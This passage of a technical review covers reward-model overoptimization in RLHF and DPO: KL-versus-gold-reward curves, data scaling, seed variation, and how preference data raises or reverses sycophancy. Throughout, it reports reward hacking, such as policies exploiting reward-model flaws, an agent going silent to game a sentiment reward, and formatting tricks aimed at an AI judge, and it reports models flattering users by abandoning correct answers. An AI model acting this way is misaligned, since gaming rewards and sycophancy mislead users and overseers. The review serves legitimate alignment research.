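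| KL from starting model | Gold gain, β = 0.3 | Gold gain, β = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|
| 5 nats | 1.70 | 1.52 |
| 20 nats | 2.46 | 1.79 (peak) |
| 60 nats | 2.99 | 1.40 |
| 106 nats | 3.09 (peak) | 0.69 |
| 200 nats | 2.90 | −0.84 |

At 60 nats, the policy with the better reward model is still improving. The other is well past its peak, and by 200 nats it is worse than the starting model. The same amount of training can therefore fall before the peak in one run and after it in another. This is hard to predict from early checkpoints, because the two gains differ by only about a tenth at 5 nats. The location of the peak is also hard to estimate. If the true β is 0.3, an error of up to 10% in the estimate can put the predicted peak anywhere from 58 to 223 nats.

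Policy size mattered less. Gao and colleagues compared a 6-billion-parameter policy with the 1.2-billion-parameter one. The larger policy gained less from optimization, but its gold reward peaked at almost the same KL. Because they tested only two sizes, this is weak evidence that the KL at the peak depends mainly on the reward model.

A developer can also replace the reward model partway through, using fresh judgments of the current policy's responses. If k rounds each cover a distance d/k and the coefficients stay the same, adding up the gains gives

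R = d · (α − β · log d + β · log k)

After k rounds of retraining, the peak would move to k times its original distance, or k² times its original KL. With β = 0.4, two rounds would move it from 20 nats to 80. Gao and colleagues did not test this and expect it to fail for large k. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, a 2026 survey, reports that repeated retraining slows overoptimization but that each further round helps less.

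### How far more comparisons help

More training data can also improve a reward model. Gao and colleagues found that proxy reward models of every size did little better than chance when trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons. Repeating the same data barely helped. One pass over 2,000 comparisons gave a validation loss of 0.686, where guessing gives 0.693. Four passes lowered it only to 0.684, while a single pass over 8,000 comparisons lowered it to 0.655. More data led to higher gold reward and less overoptimization, but they found no clean formula for how the coefficients depend on the amount of data.

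*Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* proposes one, which adds a KL budget of K nats to the square-root rule for M comparisons mentioned in the previous section. The achievable gain grows roughly as

√min(log M, K)

The theory treats the gold rewards of possible responses as independent draws from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. The best of n such draws exceeds the average by about σ · √(2 log n). M comparisons involve at most 2M responses, and only a fraction p of those are relevant to a given prompt, so the average gain from the data is at most σ · √(2 log(1 + 2pM)). Separately, any policy within K nats of the starting model can gain at most σ · √(2K). The lower of the two limits applies, and the paper proves that a well-chosen policy can come within a constant factor of it.

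The KL budget should therefore grow in line with log(pM). A smaller budget leaves some of the information in the comparisons unused, and a larger one risks overoptimization. If p were 1%, log(pM) would be 2.3 nats for 1,000 comparisons, 4.6 for 10,000, 6.9 for 100,000 and 9.2 for a million. Each tenfold increase in data adds 2.3 nats, whatever the value of p, so adding ten nats would take about 22,000 times as many comparisons.

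These figures are not comparable with the 20 and 106 nats in the table above, because the theory applies to policies that gain reward efficiently for the KL they use, and reinforcement learning uses far more KL than best-of-N for a similar gain. The limit also describes only how high the gold reward can go, so it does not predict how fast the reward falls after too much training.

To test the rule, the researchers used a 70-billion-parameter gold model and proxies of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters. They trained each proxy on 600 to 300,000 comparisons. They then generated 8,192 responses to each of 128 new prompts, applied best-of-N or the exponential reweighting from the previous section, and recorded the highest gold reward reached. Across ten combinations of proxy size, label noise and method, a straight line in √(log M) explained 94.7% to 99.2% of the variation. The fit was loosest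 with noisy labels, about a third of which differed from the noiseless ones.

The evidence for steeply diminishing returns is strong. For the smallest proxy with noiseless labels and best-of-N, a straight line in M explained only 57% of the variation. The evidence for the square root is weaker, because log M explained almost as much in that setting (99.0%, against 99.2% for the square root) and slightly more for the same proxy with noisy labels. The fits concern the height of the peak, while the advice on how far to let the policy move comes from the theory. The experiment did not involve human judges or policy training.

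### Reward sources in larger training runs

Production-scale training shows a similar pattern, though with less control over the causes. Shen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Data Scaling Trends and Effects in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, trained models at ByteDance with several sources of reward. On tasks where a program checked the answer, test scores improved throughout training. Where a reward model compared the response with a known correct answer, scores improved until about step 2,800. Where the reward came from a Bradley–Terry model, or from a comparison with a response that such a model had selected, scores improved until about step 2,100 and then declined.

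The order is consistent with more reliable rewards delaying the peak. However, the reward source varied with the task. Programs checked work such as code, while the less reliable rewards covered tasks such as creative writing, so some of the difference may come from the tasks themselves.

Shen and colleagues also found that a high reward can be a sign of a bad response. Responses to about 90% of their newly collected prompts scored above 0.5, the score for a response as good as the reference. They read the high-scoring responses and found that many were worse than the references and exploited flaws in the reward model. These problems were more common and more severe at higher scores.

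A larger reward model helps on some benchmarks but not others. In *Does RLHF Scale?*, Hou, Du and colleagues (2024) trained a 9-billion-parameter policy against reward models of 9 and 32 billion parameters. With PPO and four sampled responses per prompt, the average score on five mostly reasoning-based benchmarks rose from 50.7 before reinforcement learning to 52.3 with the smaller reward model and 53.5 with the larger. On AlignBench, a Chinese-language test of general response quality, the smaller reward model gave better results. Hou and colleagues suggest that the larger one may have fitted noise in the human preferences. This could not have happened in the main experiments of Gao and colleagues, because their gold model labeled every pair consistently.

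As the previous section explained, training can be slow even with a perfectly accurate reward model if that model gives similar scores to the policy's likely responses. Razin and colleagues add that the spread of scores depends on the policy, so a reward model that separates one policy's responses well may barely separate another's. They found cases where training on a proxy worked better than training on the true reward because the proxy spread the scores further apart.

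### Overoptimization in DPO

DPO has no separate reward model to exploit, but it overoptimizes too. Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, 2024) trained models of 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarize Reddit posts. They used DPO and two related methods, IPO and SLiC, each at seven KL constraint strengths. They recorded how often GPT-4 preferred a model's summary to the human-written one in the dataset, and used this in place of a gold reward.

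As KL grew, this win rate rose and then fell. The runs with the loosest constraints often did best after only a quarter of one pass through the data. The 1-billion-parameter model started to overoptimize almost at once. The 6.9-billion-parameter model was less prone to this, and with IPO its win rate showed little or no decline. Gao and colleagues' formula fitted the win rates well, with about half the error of a quadratic in KL. A quadratic in √KL fitted about equally well, so the results are stronger evidence for the rise and fall than for the exact formula.

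The explanation is that the DPO loss doesn't determine how much probability the policy gives to responses outside the preference data. Suppose a prompt has three possible responses. One judge prefers the first to the second, another prefers the second to the first, and nobody has rated the third. If the first two start out equally likely, the loss is lowest whenever they stay equally likely. A policy that splits its probability evenly between them therefore has the same loss as one that puts nearly all of it on the third and splits the rest evenly. Rafailov and colleagues confirmed in a toy problem that all three methods moved substantial probability to responses outside the data. In RLHF, the policy has to find responses that the reward model overrates, whereas in DPO the policy defines its own implicit reward, so an error in that reward is already an error in the policy.

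This also makes the peak hard to detect during training. At any given model size, neither the training loss nor the accuracy of the implicit reward had a clear relationship with the win rate. Barla, Nevali and colleagues (2026), in *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution*, also warn against using validation loss to decide when to stop. They instead train several policies on separate parts of the data and give each response roughly the lowest probability that any of those policies assigns it. This method outperformed standard DPO on models of 7 to 34 billion parameters.

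### The Claude 2 experiments

All of these studies measured the general quality of responses. Sharma and colleagues instead measured sycophancy while optimizing against the reward model for Claude 2, which Anthropic had trained on human judgments of helpfulness and AI judgments of harmlessness. They used three measures:

- **Feedback sycophancy** is how much more favorably the model comments on a text when the user claims to like it than when the user claims to dislike it.
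- **Answer sycophancy** is how far the model's accuracy on factual questions shifts when the user hesitantly suggests what the answer is or isn't.
- **Mimicry sycophancy** is how often the model repeats a user's mistake about who wrote a famous poem without correcting it.

During Claude 2's reinforcement learning, feedback and mimicry sycophancy rose, while answer sycophancy did not change substantially.

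The researchers also tried best-of-N sampling with the same reward model. They sampled 32 responses per prompt from a version of Claude 1.3 trained only to be helpful, and used the reward model to choose the best of N, for N up to 32. As N grew, answer and mimicry sycophancy both fell, whereas reinforcement learning with this reward model had increased mimicry.

Sharma and colleagues leave the reason to future work, but some possible explanations follow from the previous section. The two experiments had different starting models, so mimicry may have correlated with high reward in one and low reward in the other. Best-of-N chooses among answers to the test question itself, while reinforcement learning trains on other prompts and changes the test answers indirectly. The amount of optimization may also have differed, since best-of-32 moves the response distribution only about 2.5 nats.

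A further comparison isolates the reward model better. Before scoring each conversation, the researchers added a short exchange to the beginning in which the user asks for truthful answers and the assistant agrees. With it, the same reward model consistently selected less sycophantic responses at the same N. The candidate responses and the reward model's weights were unchanged, so the added text must have made the difference by changing the scores. The result also suggests that the reward model could already detect some of the sycophancy but didn't penalize it enough. A larger reward model trained on the same judgments might have the same fault.

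In another experiment, Sharma and colleagues prompted the helpful-only model to agree with users' misconceptions and generated 4,096 responses to each. On the hardest misconceptions, the response that the Claude 2 reward model ranked highest was still sycophantic about 75% of the time. An ideal selector, which always ranks truthful responses first, still chose a sycophantic response about 25% of the time, because in those cases none of the 4,096 responses counted as truthful.

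Claude 2 was already sycophantic when its reinforcement learning began, which Sharma and colleagues take as a sign that pretraining and SFT probably contributed. This fits with a 2024 study, cited by Yao and colleagues, in which instruction tuning, usually a form of SFT, increased sycophancy. Sharma and colleagues add that a reward model that strongly penalized sycophancy should have removed it during reinforcement learning, but the sycophancy persisted.

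### Falling gold reward and rising misbehavior

Sycophancy can rise before training reaches the gold-reward peak, because gold reward depends on the whole response and sycophancy is only one feature of it. Suppose that training makes answers clearer, which adds 1 point of gold reward, but also raises the share of sycophantic answers from 20% to 50%. If sycophancy lowers an answer's gold reward by 2 points, the average penalty grows by 0.6 points, and the average gold reward still rises by 0.4. Gold reward can also fall while sycophancy stays the same, for example if the policy learns to pad its answers.

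When judges like being agreed with, sycophancy can rise along with the measured gold reward from the first step of training, without overoptimization in the sense Gao and colleagues use. In their experiments, overoptimization comes from the difference between the proxy and the process that labels the data. Sycophancy that judges reward comes from the difference between the labels and what people really intend, which Gao and colleagues note is outside their set-up.

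In that case, a more accurate reward model can make matters worse. In the earlier example, the reward gap in favor of agreement is one unit and the starting rate of agreement is 20%. If a weak reward model has learned only half of that gap, the ideal policy at t = 2 agrees 40% of the time. If the reward model reproduces the judges exactly, the ideal policy agrees 65% of the time. Yet the second reward model predicts the judges better, and it would probably allow more training before the gold reward peaked.

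Telling these cases apart requires measuring sycophancy and gold reward on the same checkpoints. Gao and colleagues did not measure sycophancy, and Sharma and colleagues did not report a gold reward for Claude 2's training run. Their results therefore do not show whether feedback and mimicry sycophancy rose while Claude 2's responses were still improving overall or after they had started getting worse.

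## Does a training step mean the same thing in two different runs?

Two runs at step 1,000 may have changed their policies by very different amounts, because the developer chooses how many responses go into each step, how large each update is, and how strongly the KL penalty limits change in the policy. Plotting a behavior against KL divergence instead of steps corrects for much of this difference when the runs use the same training method, but it can mislead when the methods differ.

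### What goes into a step

Some of the clearest figures come from RLVR, which uses the same training loop as RLHF. *Closing the Loop* (Marchenko, Bezrukov and colleagues, 2026) trained a 1.4-billion-parameter model on math problems. Each step used 32 prompts with 8 responses to each, or 256 responses in total. In *PRIOR* (2026), each step used 512 questions with 5 responses to each, or 2,560. A 140-step run in the first study therefore used 35,840 responses, while a 32-step run in the second used 81,920.

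The learning rate, which sets the size of each update, can matter even more. One of Marchenko and colleagues' runs used a learning rate of 10⁻⁵ and had a KL divergence of about 0.084 from its starting model after 140 steps. Four other runs used a tenth of that rate and stayed near 0.0002, even though the longest lasted 421 steps. A plot of any behavior in those four runs would have looked flat because the policy had hardly changed.

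The number of responses per prompt also affects how much a step can change the policy. GRPO compares responses to the same prompt, so a group in which every response earns the same reward has no effect. If a model solves each question 77% of the time, all responses in a group are correct 27% of the time with five responses and 12% of the time with eight. In a run by Marchenko and colleagues with this average success rate, KL reached only 0.003 in 140 steps. The run that reached 0.084 had the same batch size and learning rate, but a different starting checkpoint and an initial success rate of about 30%. Reward models seldom give two responses exactly the same score, so this problem is less severe in preference training.

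Converting steps to responses or compute would not fully align the two runs' curves. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), a survey, reports that larger batches raise the level where performance eventually settles but slow early progress for a given amount of compute. A small-batch run can therefore start ahead and later fall behind.

### How the penalty changes the distance

Gao and colleagues found that, without a KL penalty, KL grew roughly with the square of the number of steps, so ten times as many steps would give about a hundred times the KL. Successive updates that push in the same direction could explain this. Near the starting model, KL is about half the squared length of the change in the weights, where the length counts each direction by how strongly it affects the model's outputs. *Drift-Constrained Optimization* (Yuan, Gao and colleagues, 2026) uses this approximation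 to compare fine-tuning methods. If the updates push in the same direction, the length grows in proportion to the number of steps, and KL grows with the square of that number. Updates in random directions would partly cancel, and KL would grow only in proportion to the number of steps.

In Gao and colleagues' runs, KL leveled off when the penalty was strong enough. Suppose an unpenalized run follows the square rule and reaches 40 nats at step 1,000. A second run starts at the same speed, but its penalty makes it level off at 5 nats, with √KL = √5 · (1 − e^(−s/354)) at step s. The table also gives the gold reward for both runs, using the formula from the previous section with α = 1 and β = 0.4.

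| Step | KL, no penalty | Gold gain, no penalty | KL, with penalty | Gold gain, with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 250 | 2.5 | 1.29 | 1.3 | 1.08 |
| 500 | 10 | 1.71 | 2.9 | 1.34 |
| 1,000 | 40 | 1.66 | 4.4 | 1.48 |

At step 1,000, the unpenalized policy is about nine times as far from the starting model in KL as the penalized policy, which has moved only as far as the unpenalized one had by about step 333. The unpenalized policy's gold reward peaked at around step 707 and is falling, while the penalized policy's is still rising. A behavior that appears at 10 nats would show up halfway through the unpenalized run and never in the penalized one, even though both used the same reward model.

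Model size can also affect how far a policy moves from its starting model in a given number of steps. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, a 6-billion-parameter policy had a lower KL divergence than a 1.2-billion-parameter one after the same number of steps. Ganguli and colleagues compared eight model sizes at equal step counts, so their policies may have been at different distances from their starting models.

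A strong penalty can also make training methods look more alike. *S2T-RLHF* (2026) compares ways of dividing the reward among the parts of a response and reports that a tighter KL constraint narrowed the differences in how far the methods moved the policy.

### Is the penalty just a form of early stopping?

Gao and colleagues varied the KL penalty while keeping the policy and reward model the same. They found that the gold reward depended only on the KL reached. A penalized run stopped improving earlier, which had the same effect as ending an unpenalized run early. If this held generally, researchers could correct for different penalties by plotting their results against KL. However, Gao and colleagues warn that they saw some evidence that this result was particularly sensitive to hyperparameters (settings chosen before training, such as the learning rate).

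*Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) later made a theoretical argument that fits this finding. It argues that the penalty shrinks the region in which training maximizes a flawed reward but doesn't correct the flaw. This explains why a penalty might delay overoptimization without preventing it, but it doesn't prove that penalized and unpenalized runs pass through equally good policies.

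Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026) provide the strongest contrary evidence in *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. They trained Qwen 2.5 models of three sizes to follow instructions and stopped each run early, based on its win rate during training. If the penalty only acted like early stopping, the unpenalized runs should have done about as well as the penalized ones. Instead, win rates were higher with the penalty at every size: 16.9% versus 12.8% for the 0.5-billion-parameter model, 27.6% versus 21.7% for the 1.5-billion model, and 52.8% versus 44.2% for the 3-billion model. The test somewhat favored the penalty, because the researchers tried several penalty strengths and kept the best. It also compared the best policies found, which may have had different KLs.

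Ackermann and colleagues' experiment with resets compares gold reward and KL directly. At regular intervals, they replaced the reference model in the KL penalty with the current policy. For the ideal policy, several such rounds are equivalent to one round with a weaker penalty, as an earlier section showed. In practice, a 1-billion-parameter model trained with resets reached a higher gold reward at a given KL than the same model with any fixed-reference penalty they tried. Its win rate on a summarization task was 78.1%, compared with 62.2% for ordinary GRPO. Resets made no real difference for one of the four models tested. Ackermann and colleagues think that resets guide training toward policies on which the reward model is more accurate.

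This result doesn't directly contradict Gao and colleagues, who did not change the reference model. But it means that KL from the starting model is not enough to predict the gold reward, even when two runs use the same algorithm and reward model. The early-stopping rule is reasonable for comparing penalty strengths within one setup, but researchers should test it again in a new one.

The issue also affects comparisons between older and newer models. *DAPO* (2025), a training system for reasoning models, omits the penalty because such models may need to move far from where they started. Step 1,000 of such a run may be very different from step 1,000 of a penalized RLHF run.

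### Where KL works as an axis

Within a single method, plotting results against KL gives fairly clean curves. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, gold reward peaked at nearly the same KL for two policy sizes, although they took different numbers of steps to get there. *Robust Policy Optimization to Prevent Catastrophic Forgetting* (2026) reports that, for models that went through safety training and then fine-tuning on math, safety and helpfulness scores fell as KL grew, in much the same way across model sizes.

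Closely related algorithms can also produce similar curves of reward against KL. *KL-Regularised Q-Learning* (2025) varied the penalty under PPO and under a new algorithm, then plotted the reward model's score against KL at the end of training. The two curves were very similar on both a summarization and a dialogue dataset. The curves show the reward model's score, which may not match the gold reward.

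Best-of-N and reinforcement learning differ much more. The KL of best-of-N is log N − (N − 1)/N, so choosing among 1,000 responses gives a KL of 5.9 nats and choosing among 60,000 gives 10. Gao and colleagues found that reinforcement learning used far more KL than best-of-N for both improvement and overoptimization. They concluded that KL should not be used to compare the amount of optimization across methods.

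In principle, the two methods can produce the same policy. If the reward r equals log U, where U is a response's rank from 0 to 1, the reweighting factors given earlier for best-of-N and the ideal KL-penalized policy are identical at t = N − 1. *The Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment with Memory* (2026) proves a version of this result. The gap that Gao and colleagues observed therefore comes at least partly from the path reinforcement learning takes through the space of policies, including changes that don't increase the reward.

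### Why equal KL can mean different behavior

KL reflects every change in the response distribution, whether or not it affects the behavior under study. Suppose a starting model agrees with a false belief 20% of the time. Making it agree every time, with no other change, gives a KL of log 5, or 1.6 nats. Making it always open with a greeting that it used once in a thousand responses gives a KL of 6.9 nats, but may not make it any more sycophantic.

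KL limits how much a behavior can change, but the limit is useful only when KL is small. *TMS* (2026) uses Pinsker's inequality to bound the change in any score between 0 and 1. The tightest form of that bound is √(KL/2). In the earlier example, where agreement rises from 20% to 40% at 0.11 nats, the bound allows a change of 23 percentage points, close to the actual 20. The bound reaches 100 points at 2 nats, so it rules out nothing for the many RLHF runs that go well beyond that.

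In *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024) show that behavior can change a lot within a modest KL limit. They trained an agent to play a teacher in a conversation and rewarded it for positive sentiment in the student's replies. An empty reply counted as neutral and received half the maximum reward. With a limit of 20 nats for the whole 256-token conversation, the agent learned to say nothing, which led the student to say nothing too. Most of the KL came from the first few silent turns. After that, the starting model also predicted more silence, so staying silent added almost no KL. Even with a limit of 10 nats, an AI judge preferred the starting model's conversations about 85% of the time.

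Yuan and colleagues found that the direction of change mattered in SFT too. When they trained Qwen3-8B on 300,000 science questions with only the final answers, KL rose throughout, while reasoning performance fell at first and never clearly exceeded its starting level. Training only certain layers on the same data improved performance on the target task and preserved other abilities.

The strongest evidence for using KL to compare training methods comes from forgetting, the loss of old abilities during training on a new task. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) trained models with SFT and reinforcement learning and plotted forgetting against KL. In a small image-classification experiment, a single curve fitted both methods and explained 96% of the variation in forgetting. In language models, a single curve explained 71%. KL may track forgetting well because forgetting reflects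 broad damage to many abilities. Sycophancy depends more on which responses become more likely, so KL may not track it as well.

Researchers also calculate KL in ways that are not interchangeable. Shenfeld and colleagues average over the starting model's responses, whereas the usual RLHF penalty averages over the trained model's. If a model goes from agreeing 20% of the time to always agreeing, KL is infinite by the first method and 1.6 nats by the second. Some studies also report KL per token (a word or piece of a word) and others per response. The per-response value is the sum over all tokens (*Sparse but Critical*, 2026), so 0.01 nats per token amounts to 2 nats over 200 tokens and 20 nats over 2,000. Cohen and colleagues recommend the per-response total because a single early change can alter the rest of the response.

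### Proxy reward as an alternative

One advantage of proxy reward is that training directly increases it. Reinforcement learning and best-of-N looked much more alike when Gao and colleagues plotted gold reward against proxy reward than when they plotted it against KL. At first, reinforcement learning needed a larger proxy gain than best-of-N to reach the same gold reward, but it later reached a higher gold reward.

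The KL penalty also affects this axis. At a given KL, Gao and colleagues' penalized runs had a higher proxy reward than the unpenalized runs but the same gold reward. Matching runs by proxy reward would therefore make the penalized ones look worse.

Comparing runs with different reward models is harder still. Gao and colleagues first shifted each reward model's scores so that the starting policy averaged zero, then rescaled them using the gold model's confidence in its preferences. Most developers have no gold model. Even after rescaling, a two-point gain could come from agreeing with users in one run and from giving clearer answers in another. To compare DPO runs this way, a researcher would first have to choose a reward model to score the responses.

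### Checkpoints and finished runs

Developers often lower the learning rate over the course of a run, so a checkpoint halfway through a long run differs from the end of a run half as long. Suppose the learning rate falls linearly to zero over 1,000 steps. By step 500, the sum of the learning rates is 1.5 times the total for a 500-step run that starts at the same rate and also falls linearly to zero. If distance grows in proportion to this sum, and KL with the square of distance, the checkpoint from the long run has 2.25 times the KL of the short run's final model. The long run is also still training at half its initial learning rate at step 500, whereas the short run's last updates are very small.

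Rafailov and colleagues come close to making this comparison. They found the rise and fall in win rate described earlier among models that had finished one pass through the data, and again when they added four intermediate checkpoints from each run. This suggests that intermediate checkpoints can show the general shape of the curve. But every finished run used the same amount of data, so the experiment doesn't show whether a short run with its own schedule would match a checkpoint from a longer one.

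Ackermann and colleagues offer more direct evidence that timing matters. After each reset, the proxy reward rose quickly and then leveled off, and the reward model became more accurate on the policy's responses only after that. Two checkpoints with nearly the same proxy reward could therefore differ in how reliable that reward was.

### Variation between seeds

Even two runs with identical settings can produce different models if they start from different random seeds, which determine such things as the order of the data. Several studies have repeated training to measure this variation:

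| Study | Repeated runs | Variation in the result |
|---|---|---|
| *PRIOR* | 3 each from two SFT models | Standard deviation of 0.19 and 1.08 points in accuracy |
| *SD-Search* (2026) | 5 per method | Standard deviation of 0.8 points with reinforcement learning, 0.7 with SFT |
| *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (2025) | 3 | At most 1.5 points either way in the fitted performance ceiling |
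| Ackermann and colleagues, 0.5-billion-parameter model, no penalty | 3 per reward source | Standard deviation of 0.3 points with rule-based rewards, 3.8 with an AI judge |

The last row is probably the most relevant to preference training. Like a reward model, the AI judge had weaknesses, and the policy learned to exploit them with extra brackets and formatting tags. Three runs are too few to estimate a standard deviation well, but a tenfold difference is hard to dismiss. The choice of test questions adds further uncertainty. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) reports that the variation between training runs was about twice the sampling error of its 1,000-question benchmark, so error bars based only on the number of questions would have been much too narrow.

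Repeating only the reinforcement learning stage misses variation from the earlier stages. Ackermann and colleagues reran their whole 1.5-billion-parameter pipeline twice, including SFT and reward model training. The reward models differed in accuracy, and with an ordinary KL penalty, the policies trained on the less accurate ones did worse. Two developers following the same recipe could therefore get different curves even if the reinforcement learning stage had no randomness.

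The law school test used a single run, and variation of this size would affect some of its conclusions more than others. The gap between Black and white students moved by about 25 percentage points in all, which is large compared with any of the variations in the table, although those come from other models and mostly concern accuracy. The step at which the model reached parity is much less certain. The gap closed by about 2.7 points per hundred steps, so a 4-point shift between seeds would move parity from step 600 to about step 450 or 750.

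## Can different preference data reverse the curve?

Different preference data can reverse the curve, at least for one kind of sycophancy. Blank, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization*, trained copies of one starting model on the same pairs of responses for the same number of updates. Sycophancy roughly tripled with the original labels, but fell almost to zero when they reversed the labels so that the worse response in each pair counted as the better one. Older experiments with helpfulness and harmlessness data showed a similar reversal during training.

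### The data and the test

Most of the experiments use OLMo 3, an openly documented model family from the Allen Institute for AI. The 7-billion-parameter version goes through SFT, then DPO, then RLVR. Its DPO data has about 260,000 pairs from three sources:

- **Strong-over-weak pairs (125,000).** The 32-billion-parameter model Qwen3-32B wrote every chosen response, and the much smaller Qwen3-0.6B wrote every rejected one. No judge compared them.
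- **Judge-selected pairs (125,000).** GPT-4.1 picked the winning and losing responses from a pool of 23 open models.
- **Multi-turn pairs (10,000).** These contain longer conversations.

In the sycophancy test, the model answers a multiple-choice question from MMLU, a broad test of academic and professional knowledge, and the user then disputes the answer. Blank and colleagues used 11 challenges, ranging from "Are you sure?" to "That's wrong! Acknowledge the mistake." The score is the share of correct answers that the model changes to wrong ones, averaged over the challenges.

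The study used only questions that all 49 models initially answered correctly. Of 14,042 questions, 1,032 qualified, and the researchers used 1,000 of them. Most of these questions are easy. Because every model starts with the correct answer, the test also can't distinguish a model that keeps correct answers from one that never changes any answer.

### Equal training, opposite results

| Preference data for OLMo 3 7B | Pairs | Correct answers changed |
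|---|---|---|
| None (SFT model) | 0 | 12.5% |
| Full mix (official DPO model) | 260,000 | 31.6% |
| Judge-selected pairs only | 125,000 | 21.1% |
| Strong-over-weak pairs only | 125,000 | 38.1% |
| Strong-over-weak pairs, labels reversed | 125,000 | 0.6% |

The 38.1% comes from the paper's detailed results, while its main text gives 35%. The later RLVR stage left the official model's rate almost unchanged, at 33.0%.

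The models in the last three rows were each trained for one pass through the data in batches of 128 pairs, or about 980 updates. Counting steps or comparisons would put all three at the same point on the horizontal axis. KL divergence might separate them, but Blank and colleagues don't report it.

A change in the data can also look like an effect of training amount. The SFT model, the model trained on judge-selected pairs and the official DPO model had 0, 980 and 2,030 preference updates, and their sycophancy rates were 12.5%, 21.1% and 31.6%. Plotted in that order, these rates would look like a steady response to more preference training, but the official DPO model also had different data. Training on the strong-over-weak pairs alone produced more sycophancy than the official DPO model showed, with half as many updates.

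As a side effect, training on the reversed labels lowered the model's accuracy on the full MMLU test from 56% to 39%. Much of this drop came from answers with no readable choice, mostly because the model had picked up Qwen3-0.6B's wordy style and hit the length limit. Only about half of the readable answers were correct, so the training probably damaged more than the model's style.

The wording of the challenge also matters. Blank and colleagues tried six challenges that named a specific wrong answer. The SFT model gave in to these 97.5% of the time and the official DPO model 96.7%. The large rise seen in the main test did not appear, but the SFT model's rate was already so high that it left almost no room for one. Reversing the labels still lowered the rate to 81.7%.

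### Why the contrast between teachers matters

The strong-over-weak recipe comes from *The Delta Learning Hypothesis* (Geng, Ivison and colleagues, 2025), which proposed that a model can learn from the difference between two responses even when neither is better than what it already writes. In a toy experiment, a model initially wrote an average of 5.9 bold section headings per response. Fine-tuning it to imitate responses with three headings lowered the average to 4.4. With DPO, the model learned the direction of the difference between the responses. Training it to prefer three headings to two raised the average to 81.1, far beyond either example, and the reverse preference lowered it to 1.1.

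A short derivation shows why this can happen. Let p_C(y) and p_R(y) be the probabilities that the chosen and rejected teachers write response y. Given two responses A and B, one from each teacher, the probability that A came from the chosen teacher is

p_C(A) · p_R(B) / [p_C(A) · p_R(B) + p_C(B) · p_R(A)] = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where r(y) = log[p_C(y) / p_R(y)]

This is the Bradley–Terry formula from earlier, with the log-ratio of the two teachers' probabilities as the reward. The ideal policy multiplies each starting probability by (p_C / p_R)^t, so a response can gain probability even if the chosen teacher rarely writes it, as long as the rejected teacher writes it even less often. Reversing the labels changes the sign of the reward.

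Qwen3-32B changes 13.6% of its correct answers under challenge, and Qwen3-0.6B changes 0.6%. Both rates are fairly low for this test, but the larger model's is more than 20 times the smaller's. The student ended at 38.1%, well above its chosen teacher.

Comparisons between training methods also suggest that the contrast between chosen and rejected responses contributes to sycophancy. When Blank and colleagues fine-tuned the SFT model on only the chosen responses from the full mix, sycophancy rose to 21.3%, an increase less than half as large as under DPO. Smaller updates are unlikely to explain this, because the learning rate was five times that of DPO. Six other methods that learn from both good and bad examples (KTO, IPO, ORPO, SimPO and two versions of APO) gave rates of 32% to 45%. Some of these figures are unreliable. For example, nearly half of the answers after the challenge were unreadable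 with one version of APO.

To test the idea more widely, the researchers generated new responses to the strong-over-weak prompts with nine teachers from the Qwen3, OLMo 2 and Llama 3 families, and trained 15 more models. The log-ratio of the teachers' own sycophancy rates, ln(s_C / s_R), predicted each student's rate with an R² of 0.76. The judge-selected data fitted the same trend when the researchers averaged the rates of the models that wrote the responses.

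However, the derivation concerns responses to the training prompts, and Blank and colleagues substitute sycophancy rates from a different set of prompts. That step is an approximation, and the correlation is the evidence for it. The correlation has a weakness, because larger teachers were usually also more sycophantic. Two pairs of teachers separate these properties, since in each the smaller model was the more sycophantic one:

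| Chosen teacher (its own rate) | Rejected teacher (its own rate) | Student's rate |
|---|---|---|
| OLMo 2 7B (46.4%) | OLMo 2 32B (27.1%) | 17.9% |
| OLMo 2 32B (27.1%) | OLMo 2 7B (46.4%) | 11.9% |
| Qwen3 4B (6.7%) | Qwen3 14B (5.3%) | 6.6% |
| Qwen3 14B (5.3%) | Qwen3 4B (6.7%) | 24.5% |

The student's sycophancy rate started at 12.5%. With the OLMo 2 teachers, the student became more sycophantic when the more sycophantic teacher supplied the chosen responses. With the Qwen3 teachers, it became more sycophantic when the larger teacher supplied them, even though that teacher was slightly less sycophantic. The paper's detailed results list 16 single-teacher pairings, including OLMo 3's own. The sign of the log-ratio and the relative size of the teachers each correctly predict whether the student ended above or below 12.5% in 14 of them.

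The log-ratio predicts how large the change is better than size order alone, which explains only about 59% of the variation. Even so, students may be learning something broader than sycophancy. Several of the challenges tell the model to correct itself, so a model that got better at following instructions might also give in more often. The reversed-label experiment does not rule this out, because reversing the labels also reverses any preference for following instructions.

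### A signal spread across the data

If a small number of sycophantic examples caused the rise, a developer could find and delete them. Blank and colleagues looked for such examples in several ways. Only 4% of the pairs involve more than one turn, and the user makes a factual correction in only 11 pairs in the whole dataset. In those 11, both responses comply with the user's request and differ only in quality.

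They also had an AI judge rate how strongly each response endorsed the user's stated or implied position. When exactly one response in a pair endorsed a claim, it was the chosen response 10.6% of the time if the claim was false and 87.3% of the time if it was true. The labels on those prompts favor accuracy, so by the covariance result, optimization should reduce agreement with false claims there. The rise on the two-turn test apparently came from generalization, in which training on other differences between the teachers changed how the model responds to a challenge.

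Next, Blank and colleagues tried to filter the data with a method from Xiao and Aranguri (2026), *Probe-Based Data Attribution*. The method records how a model's internal activations differ between the old and new behavior. It then ranks training pairs by how closely the difference between their chosen and rejected responses matches that pattern. Removing up to 60,000 of the top-ranked pairs had little effect on sycophancy.

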